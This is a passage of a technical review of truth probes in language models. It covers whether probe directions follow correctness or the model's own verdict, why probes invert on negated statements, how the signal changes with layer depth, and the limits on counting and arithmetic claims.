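An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. If the model rejects one in ten of its correct answers and endorses one in ten of its wrong ones, W_mix misorders a correct and a wrong answer only when the model rejects the correct one and endorses the wrong one. This happens for 1 pair in 100, so W_mix has an AUROC of 0.99 for correctness even though it misorders every such pair.

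#### What transferred

Lu fitted the directions on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to the conflict cases in the other set. The figures are averages over the layers between 40% and 80% of each model's depth, which avoids picking the best layer after seeing the results.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | W_meta, AUROC for self-judgement | W_truth, AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
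| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → Movies | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies → Math | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → Movies | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies → Math | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → Movies | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies → Math | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → Movies | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Movies → Math | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction was inverted every time, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, although the confidence interval for OLMo-3-7B from Movies to Math includes 0.5. Math questions require several steps of calculation, while Movies questions require recalling a name, so a direction that works on both is unlikely to depend on the subject matter.

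Researchers who train truth probes normally have no self-judgement labels, so Lu also computed an ordinary difference of means from the correct and wrong answers. Although its labels came from the answer key, this direction ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones in all eight transfers, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

Transfer between subjects explains only part of the difficulty. Even when Lu fitted and tested W_truth on different questions from the same set, its AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, with 0.693.

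#### Why the correctness direction inverts

On conflict cases, correctness and self-judgement rank the answers in opposite orders, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is the same result as 0.833 for self-judgement. The direction that Lu built to follow correctness is following self-judgement in these cases, so the low score does not mean that the model represents truth in reverse.

The simple model shows how this can happen even though W_truth compares only answers with the same self-judgement. The axes were perpendicular in the worked example, but if they are not, a difference in self-judgement also moves an answer along W_truth. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the axes. A wrong answer that the model endorses then outscores a correct answer that it rejects by −4α² + 4αβc. For α = 1 and β = 2, this is −4 + 8c, so W_truth inverts when c exceeds 0.5, which means the axes are less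 than 60 degrees apart.

The labels could cause such an overlap. Lu reduces the self-judgement to yes or no, but a model may give "yes" a probability of 0.95 when its answer is correct and 0.75 when it is wrong. Both answers would be labelled as endorsed, so the correct and wrong endorsed answers would still differ in confidence.

Another of Lu's analyses uses all four groups and compares only answers to the same question. In all eight transfers, the W_truth score rises with both correctness (coefficients between 0.10 and 0.23) and self-judgement (between 0.35 and 0.69). Between two answers that the model judges alike, the correct one therefore tends to have the higher W_truth score. Some information about correctness transfers, but self-judgement outweighs it whenever the two conflict.

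#### Controls and the selected sample

A model might simply endorse answers to which it assigns high probability, a rival explanation that also applied to Marks and Tegmark's statements. For OLMo-3-7B on Math, the average log probability of the answer predicts self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.768 on the conflict cases, without any probe. Lu removed the part of each score that the answer's probability and length could predict, and then compared the AUROC of W_meta for self-judgement with that of W_truth for correctness. The AUROC for self-judgement remained higher in all eight transfers, by between 0.18 and 0.75. Shuffled labels and random directions produced no comparable difference. The result also held when Lu matched the conflict cases by length, and when the directions came from differences between two answers to the same question, which removes the effect of question difficulty.

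Lu also tested the directions on off-policy answers by placing answer letters in the model's turn for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. W_meta had AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823 for self-judgement, and W_truth had AUROCs from 0.206 to 0.487 for correctness. Whether the model would endorse an answer seems to matter more here than who wrote it.

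The main limit is that the sample contains only questions that a model answered both correctly and wrongly within eight attempts, and only pairs with two clear self-judgements. For OLMo-3-7B on Math, 362 of 5,549 questions remained. Correctness and self-judgement often conflict in such a sample. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed about three quarters of its wrong Math answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its correct Movies answers. The figures therefore show what the directions follow when correctness and self-judgement conflict, but not how often they conflict in normal use.

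Lu also tested only differences between averages. A probe trained on the conflict cases, or a non-linear one, might separate the two variables better. A "Yes" to the follow-up question could reflect an assessment of whether the answer is right, but it could also reflect other things, such as how familiar the answer looks or a tendency not to retract it. On Math, it could partly reflect the kind of digit matching that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. The prompt asks for reasoning followed by a final answer, so if the model carries a mistake from its reasoning into its answer, the digits would still match.

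Within these limits, the experiment shows that producing and judging an answer share a signal, since the activation at the end of an answer predicts the verdict the model will give on it. But when that verdict differs from the truth, the signal tracks the verdict more closely.

### Written statements and the model's own sentences

Most truth probes are trained on statements written by people or generated from templates. Azaria and Mitchell tested truth probing on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, with moderately encouraging results. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the test in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got an AUROC of 0.77 at the best layer, but they doubted that the training data was realistic. Its false statements were made by random substitution and include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model is unlikely to write.

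Their first remedy was to choose false statements that were plausible to the model. For the element tantalum, whose symbol is Ta, the original data had the false symbol Cs, and the new data had Tm. Probes trained on the original data still worked on the new statements, though less well. For Llama 2-7b at layer 16, their average accuracy was 74% on the new statements, against about 83% on the original ones. Training on the new statements raised accuracy on them only to 77%.

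The second remedy was to use the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues prompted each model ten times with quiz questions from TriviaQA and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. They kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. This produced pairs such as "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

Probes trained on written statements did not generalise well to these generated sentences, and moving the cutoff did not help. Probes trained and tested on the generated sentences hardly did better. Their average accuracy at the best layer was 59% for Llama 2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b, where guessing gives 50%. The change from written to generated text therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

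The choice of questions probably explains much of this. A model that answers a question correctly only half the time has no firm answer to it, and its own judgement can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If Lu's result also holds for these models, a probe that follows self-judgement would do badly on such questions. The dataset also keeps the answers without their questions. The model wrote these sentences, but the probe reads them much as it would any bare statement, so the study changes who wrote the claim more clearly than it changes the task.

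### Probes trained on balanced labels

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Bhandari and colleagues suspected that probes trained on a model's answers learn shortcuts. For example, if short answers are more often correct in the training data, a probe can score well by measuring length, but it will then fail on data where length doesn't predict correctness.

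Their solution is to append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and to train the probe on whether that word fits:

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | fits |
| Correct | False | does not fit |
| Wrong | True | does not fit |
| Wrong | False | fits |

All four combinations are equally common, so neither the length of an answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using the activation at the appended word as input. They tested these networks without retraining on HaluEval, a benchmark for false answers, and PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on plain correct and wrong labels, using the activation at the last token of the answer. Each cell below gives the AUROC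 for the balanced labels first, then for the plain ones.

| Model | TriviaQA (training set's source) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The balanced labels did better in five of six cases on new datasets, and all the results were above chance. This contradicts the pessimistic reading of Servedio and colleagues' result, which is that a model's activations contain no usable signal about its own answers. The AUROCs are modest, however, and Bhandari and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions that the model answers inconsistently.

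Balancing the labels still leaves at least one possible shortcut, based on answer length. "True" would be the right word to append to a short answer more often than not, and "False" to a long one. A neural network can learn that combination, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may do something similar. A linear probe cannot combine length with the appended word in this way, so their linear results are more convincing, although lower. The type of linear probe that performed best on TriviaQA reached 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA.

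The comparison also changes both the labels and the token that the probe reads. The appended word puts a verdict after the answer, which makes the text similar to the judging frame. Some of the improvement could come from this similarity, just as a question improved transfer between tasks in Poulis and colleagues' experiments. Training a probe on plain labels at the appended word would show how much the balancing contributes.

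When Bhandari and colleagues applied the balanced probes to the last token of the answer, with no verdict after it, the network reached an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma-2-2B but was not reliably above chance on the other two models. A network trained on Llama's activations at that token reached 0.75, so the information is present there. A probe that has learned to compare an answer with a verdict may have nothing to compare when the verdict is missing. Even so, a probe trained at a judging-like position cannot be relied on to work at the end of a produced answer.

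None of this conflicts with Lu's finding. Bhandari and colleagues did not record whether the models endorsed their answers, so their probes may detect whether the appended word fits the truth or whether it fits the model's own judgement. The balancing removes shortcuts based on the answer's wording, but not one based on the model's judgement. Telling the two apart would require cases like Lu's, where the truth and the model's judgement conflict.

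### Comparing all three frames

The experiments so far each leave out one of the three frames: passive reading, judging or producing. Poulis and colleagues had models passively read and judge the same statements, but not produce them. In Lu's experiments, models produce and judge the same answers but never read them as bare text. Any ranking of the three frames therefore has to combine results from different claims, models and token positions.

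Lu's answers could be used to test directly whether a probe follows the truth in some frames and the model's verdict in others. A researcher could turn each answer into a sentence such as "14 × 14 is 197", present it as bare text, inside a judging prompt and as the model's own answer, and score all three versions with one frozen probe. The test would rely on the wrong answers that the model endorsed and the correct ones it rejected, because its verdict differs from the truth only in those cases.

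## Why probes fail on negated statements

Inserting the word "not" into a statement can sometimes make a truth probe fail, even when the task frame stays the same and the model is only reading. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes for LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions of some of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

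| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The extra training data consisted of the affirmative version of every fact in the test and 550 negated statements about companies, a different topic. Probes trained with this data were still right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give roughly 50%, since about half of the negated statements were true.

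Levinstein and Herrmann argue that if a model has beliefs, they should be roughly consistent under negation, and so should any measurement of them. The probes' scores are not consistent in this way, so the probes are probably picking up some other feature that accompanies truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but they worry that training on labelled statements can always favour some other property that happens to match the labels.

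The word "not" seems to have affected the probes' output. A probe unaffected by it would be wrong on the negation of every fact it had classified correctly, which at layer 52 would mean an accuracy of about 19% instead of 37%. But "not" could have changed the accuracy by shifting all the scores together relative to the cutoff, so these figures don't show how the probes ranked the negated statements.

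### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024), which Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, restates and tests on a small model. They propose that truth affects activations along two directions:

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

As before, h is an activation and μ the average. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Activations for true statements shift the same way along the general truth direction, t_G, whether the statement is affirmative or negated, but they shift in opposite ways along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P.

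The product τ·p is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for both statements about Paris and Australia. So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, which here means whether the city is in the country. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that a feature of this kind, which they called "close association", might explain why probes fail on negated statements. Text probability follows the same pattern, so it is another possible explanation.

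On affirmative statements p is 1, so the true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe fitted on them points along t_G + t_P, and one fitted on negated statements points along t_G − t_P. Vicidomini computes t_G by adding these two directions and t_P by subtracting the second from the first, up to a scale factor.

For example, suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with a strength of 0.3 on t_G and 1 on t_P. The affirmative probe is then (0.3, 1), and a true negated statement has the activation (0.3, −1) after subtracting the average. Its score is 0.3 × 0.3 − 1 × 1 = −0.91. The last column gives the scores with the two strengths swapped.

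| Statement | τ | p | Score, t_P stronger | Score, t_G stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1.09 | +1.09 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −0.91 | +0.91 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +0.91 | −0.91 |

Affirmative statements score the same in the two cases, so testing on them cannot show which direction is stronger. In general, a true negated statement scores a² − b², where a is the strength on t_G and b is the strength on t_P. If b is larger, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If a = b, every negated statement scores zero, and the probe does no better than chance on them.

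Vicidomini tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in four forms, like the four statements about Paris. At layer 14, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The activations therefore separated true negated statements from false ones, but the affirmative direction ranked them backwards. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_P was about 1.6 times as strong as t_G.

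In a second test, Vicidomini looked for the main axis along which true and false statements differ, using affirmative and negated pairs without labelling which were which. That axis had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction t_P and only 0.157 with the general truth direction t_G. A search for the most prominent difference between true and false statements can therefore find a direction that tracks whether a statement's terms are associated rather than whether the statement is true.

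### The balance shifts with depth

The strengths of the two directions change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on bare affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on negated ones at every layer. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 through layer 10 and then recovered in the middle layers.

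They also measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each direction:

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

If the shares of t_G and t_P are roughly proportional to their squared strengths, they fit the formula a² − b². At layer 7, a² − b² is clearly negative, so the probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. At layer 12, it is about zero. By layer 16, t_G has the larger share and t_P is fading. Once t_G is stronger, the probe should rank negated statements correctly.

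Bürger and colleagues found two directions of similar importance because they analysed layer 12, where one was overtaking the other. Poulis and colleagues therefore describe the two-dimensional account as a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how it represents truth. The equation may still describe each layer, but its strengths have to be measured separately for each one. Association alone accounts for most of the difference between true and false statements at layer 7, while truth alone accounts for most of it in later layers.

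The early probes seem to detect something close to association, such as whether Paris and France belong together. A natural reading is that the model first computes this association and only later combines it with "not". Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading because a probe that only detected "not" could not distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia".

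Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false city statements separated in opposite directions depending on whether the statements were affirmative or negated. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned. In the same model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y", though neither form contains "not". In LLaMA-2-70B, both forms separated along a common direction. The problem may therefore be more general and arise when a model has to combine a familiar relation with a word that reverses it.

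A layer chosen for its accuracy on affirmative statements can still be one where the affirmative direction inverts. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, and the direction inverts there even though the layer is halfway through the model.

Depth cannot explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements even in three late layers of LLaMA 30b, where the account above would predict success. Their setup differed in ways that could matter. They probed the last word instead of the full stop, used more varied facts than city locations, and tested an older model.

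### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that a probe's success on negated statements depends mostly on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They compared three linear probes and a neural network to see whether the type of probe mattered. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements was above 0.5.

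| Model | Topics on which probes transferred, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

The type of probe made almost no difference except in the weakest models. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough, and that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann found comes from the model, not the probe. They argue that only more capable models have a truth direction that is consistent under negation.

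The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe at 0.55 would be of little use. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions to be about equally strong. Probes a few layers later might have transferred on all six topics. The same could be true of Llama-2-7B, so the comparison may partly measure how early each model combines a fact with "not".

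Bao and colleagues conclude that the cause of the failure is in the model's activations, while Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe has learned something other than truth. These conclusions are easier to reconcile than Bao and colleagues suggest. If association dominates the activations at some layer, almost any probe fitted there on affirmative statements will pick it up, and both conclusions will be correct.

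#### What it takes to show that a model has combined "not" with a fact

A probe can fail to transfer to negated statements even when the activations encode whether those statements are true. In Laubrock's experiment, new probes fitted on negated statements were perfectly accurate in all six base models. Laubrock takes this as evidence that the combination of fact and negation is available in every model.

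High accuracy on a dataset of only negated statements does not seem enough to show that a model represents their truth. When every statement contains "not", the true ones are exactly those whose city and country don't belong together. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country are associated and reversing the answer, even if the model never combined the fact with the negation.

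A harder test is whether one linear probe can rank both affirmative and negated statements by truth. Suppose the activations contained only two relevant features, association and the presence of "not". A linear probe gives association a single weight. A positive weight ranks affirmative statements correctly but negated ones in reverse, and a negative weight does the opposite. The presence of "not" shifts every negated statement's score by the same amount, so it cannot correct the ranking. A linear probe can therefore succeed on both kinds of statement only if the model has already computed another feature, such as truth itself. The affirmative probes of Poulis and colleagues pass this test from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B onwards.

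The same reasoning suggests training on both affirmative and negated statements, so that association no longer predicts the label. *Social Priors*, for example, derived its truth direction from statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, along with their negations. Tiwari and colleagues likewise regressed activations on truth and polarity, kept only the truth part, t_G, and broke that probe down into features. Bao and colleagues consider a separate t_G probe unnecessary for capable models, because they expect t_G to be similar to the affirmative direction in those models. The results by layer suggest that omitting the separate probe is safe only in later layers.

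### When the model mishandles "not"

A model may also get negation wrong in its own output, which is a different failure from a probe misclassifying negated statements. Two circuit studies, which trace how particular components produce an output, examine the model's errors in the producing frame.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right answer ("mammal") and a wrong one ("frog"). Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer in 95.2% of affirmative sentences but only 50.5% of negated ones, which is no better than chance. Yet adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer in 97.4% of cases, though often not by enough to change which answer it preferred.

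Zhou and colleagues traced the effect through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

1. Attention heads carry information about "not" to the position of "amphibian".
2. Middle-layer heads bring a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" to the end of the sentence.
3. Later components use that representation to raise the probability of suitable answers such as "mammal".
4. Other attention heads in the later layers work against this by promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog".

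The researchers tested the last step by stopping attention heads in later layers from moving information from the rest of the sentence into the final token. Accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% when the blocking started at the best layer. Late shortcuts therefore explain part of the failure, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

Newer models still have this difficulty. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after checking that the model could answer the ordinary version. The models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some repetitions may occur because models treat such an odd question as a typo. But models also repeated an answer more often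 when they were more confident of it, which suggests that stronger associations are harder to override.

Yoon and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifts the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction regardless of the question. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of the cases where the model had changed it. The shift weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens an alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues thus attribute more to suppression of the original answer than Zhou and colleagues do, perhaps because the tasks differ. In both accounts, information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt by the middle layers, but the original association can still determine the model's answer after that.

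Neither study fitted a truth probe, so the competition they describe is only analogous to the one between t_P and t_G. Laubrock's data allow a more direct comparison because they include both a probe's ranking of negated statements and the model's answers about them. The probes in this test were fitted on affirmative statements, unlike the perfect probes above. All values are AUROCs converted from d′.

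| Model | Affirmative probe on negated statements | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Apertus, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.99 |

In the Apertus base model, the probe and the answers are both inverted. The model mishandles "not", and the probe's errors may reflect that. Laubrock suggests that the answers followed the same association-like direction, but did not test this statement by statement. In the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model, the answers are nearly perfect while the probe reaches only 0.69, so the model handles the negation and the errors come from the probe. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a low probe score alone, so they also need the model's answers.

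### Whether asking for a verdict helps

Laubrock asked all the models in this comparison to judge the statements, and probed each model two thirds of the way through its layers. The probes still inverted in both base models, so asking a model to judge a statement does not by itself remove the failure.

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers much more accurate. To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock joined the lower layers of the base model to the upper layers of the fine-tuned one. In both families, the answers stayed accurate when the first 8 of the 32 layers came from the base model, but the improvement was lost when the first 16 did. The important changes are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16. This is roughly the depth at which t_G overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B, although the models and prompts are different.

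A question might still reduce the problem without removing it. Laubrock did not run the same test on bare statements, so it is unclear whether the inversion would have been worse without the question. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between affirmative and negated statements under every judging prompt, but report this only from 60% of the model's depth onwards. At those depths, probes fitted on bare statements also transfer well. The effect of a judging question at layers 4 to 10, where the passive probe inverts, remains untested.

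## How the signal changes with depth and task difficulty

Probes regain accuracy on negated statements in deeper layers because a model needs several layers to combine "not" with a fact. Other claims need even more layers. A difference between two task frames at a single layer may therefore mean only that the model has finished processing the claim in one frame but not yet in the other.

### What different layers do

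The evidence is uneven for the common view that a language model works in three stages: early layers put the wording together, middle layers retrieve and combine facts, and late layers prepare the next token.

The evidence is clearest for the early layers. Many words enter a model as several tokens, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve models join these tokens mostly in the first 6–30% of their layers.

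There is also good evidence that late layers settle the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, translated the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later. They checked this by patching an activation from a prompt that called for "positive" or "negative" into a multiple-choice prompt. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

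The middle stage is the least certain. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, but most changes elsewhere preserved 72–95% of the model's accuracy. Such swaps would break a model in which each layer depended strictly on the one before. Lad et al. propose four stages, but call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also concludes that most layers do not build step by step on the ones before.

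Fact retrieval also happens outside the middle layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) located it in early layers at the tokens that name the entity, and in middle-to-late layers at the last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the components involved also differ between model families.

Researchers disagree about whether harder tasks use more layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that models underuse the second half of their layers, and that deeper models mostly spread the same computation over more layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found a partial exception with family stories in which the model has to supply the last relation, for example that the sister of Michael's son is Michael's daughter. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the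 right word became readable several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

### Simple facts early, sums and counts late

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and also found differences between tasks. On bare statements, probes for simple facts were almost perfect in early to middle layers. Probes for single-operation sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 and became accurate much later in the network. Probes for counts over five or six cities did too.

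The truth signal emerged as early for counts over two cities as for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model takes a shortcut, since "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" requires only checking that both cities are in France.

The delay for sums fits the finding of Bertolazzi and colleagues that small models compute sums mostly in their higher layers.

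The early result for cities is probably weaker evidence about truth in general, since the earliest of these probes seem to detect only whether a city and a country are associated. Vicidomini used more varied facts, such as people's native languages and the makers of products, and found truth most readable between about 36% and 63% of the way through 14 small models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise found that probe accuracy on statements peaks in the middle layers. *DRIFT* (2026) found the peak around layer 20 of 28 for answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated itself.

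The truth direction also changes with depth. For simple facts and two-city counts, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction changes sharply between the early and late layers, then stays similar from layer to layer. Some similarity is expected because each layer only adds to a running total, but that would not explain the abrupt change. Directions for the larger counts and for arithmetic stabilize less clearly. This could be partly noise, since a probe that barely separates true from false has a poorly determined direction.

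### Choosing a layer

Many studies probe only one layer. One way to choose it, which Bao and colleagues used, is to compare the distance between the true and false classes with the spread inside each class:

R = (‖μ⁺ − μ‖² + ‖μ⁻ − μ‖²) / (Var⁺ + Var⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false claims, μ is the overall average, and Var⁺ and Var⁻ are the variances within each class. The squared distances and variances are averaged over all the numbers in an activation. Researchers compute R at every layer and choose the layer where it is highest.

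Poulis and colleagues found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks, partly because truth becomes available at different depths and partly because R counts all variation within a class, including variation that a probe can ignore. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and truth affects only the first, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

| | Standard deviation of first number | Standard deviation of second number | R | AUROC of a good probe |
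|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer X | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Layer Y | 0.5 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.998 |

Layer X scores much better on the ratio, but a probe does better at layer Y by giving the second number no weight. The same could happen with real sums. At layer 25, the truth direction for single-operation sums accounts for only 1% of the variance in activations, compared with 14–29% for simple facts, yet the probe still distinguishes true sums from false ones well.

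Testing a probe at every layer and keeping the best result can overstate the signal, because the best of many layers can score well by chance. Vicidomini measured this inflation on 45 pairs of true and false statements by randomly swapping the labels within pairs, then repeating the whole procedure, including the choice among 29 layers. The best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588, although the labels no longer tracked truth. The inflation can be much smaller with other data and probes. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), picking the best layer afterwards raised accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.019. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this inflation.

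Some detectors read several layers at once. The deception probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) use six, from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. In *PARALLAX* (2026), four layers together beat the best single layer by 0.017 AUROC. Vicidomini tried three ways of using the whole depth of a model and found changes between −0.015 and +0.019. Combining layers therefore improves little on a single well-chosen layer. It mainly protects against choosing a bad layer, as *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also reports for detectors of false answers.

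### Where counting and longer sums defeat the probe

For some claims no layer is good enough. The results below are for bare statements in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-city counts | Two-city counts | about 1.0 |
| Five-city counts | Five-city counts | 0.82 |
| Two-city counts | Five-city counts | 0.57 |

To find where the drop begins, Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities. A probe's accuracy on its own task fell once the list had three cities, and fell very little further with four or five. They attribute the drop to the model having to count, because the shortcut for two cities no longer works with three.

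Arithmetic shows a similar decline. Probes trained on problems with one operation do well on new problems of that kind, worse on problems with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two operations still score below 0.65 on three. In all four models, probes had difficulty with harder factual tasks.

#### Statement length

Harder statements also tend to be longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect of length. Length alone is unlikely to explain the results on the city tasks. Probes read two facts joined by "and" almost perfectly, even though the paper's example of such a statement is longer (21 words) than its five-city example (14 words). Lengthening the list from three cities to five also made little difference.

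Length is harder to exclude for arithmetic, where every added operation lengthens the expression. Adding neutral text to the simple sums would test it.

#### Can the model do the task?

A probe cannot find an answer that the model never computes. Poulis and colleagues argue that the models' inability to do the task does not explain the poor transfer to five-city counts, because a probe trained on those counts reaches 0.82. But 0.82 leaves room for many mistakes, and they did not record the models' own answers.

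Larger models make mistakes on an apparently easier task. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in a list of 3 to 15 common words. The models were right between 30% and 89% of the time. When they were wrong, a linear probe at the answer position still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases. A model can therefore have the true count in its activations and give a wrong answer.

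These probes read a number, whereas a truth probe has to detect whether a stated number is correct, which can be much harder for a linear probe. If the activation contains the true count and the stated count but no signal for whether they match, the probe has only the difference between them to work with. That difference is 0 for a true claim and might be −1 or +1 for a false one. A linear probe that gives +1 a low score has to give −1 a high one, so true claims always fall in the middle. If both errors are equally common, the AUROC is 0.5.

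A probe that can square the difference between the numbers would separate these claims perfectly, but a linear probe can do so only if the model has already computed whether the numbers match, much as it has to combine "not" with a fact. The same applies to the arithmetic tasks, because a false result can be too high or too low. The difficulty boundary could therefore be the point where a model no longer computes whether the numbers match, even if it still has the count.

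#### Non-linear and multi-token readouts

Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes at the last token, so they could not test this explanation. Results from other tasks give no general reason to expect non-linear probes to do much better. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, small neural networks did worse than linear probes on the truth of statements. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which probed how models use written reasoning, such networks beat linear probes by about 7 percentage points on a three-way classification but by almost nothing on a yes-or-no one. Non-linear probes may help more with counting and arithmetic, where the argument above gives a specific reason for a linear probe to fail.

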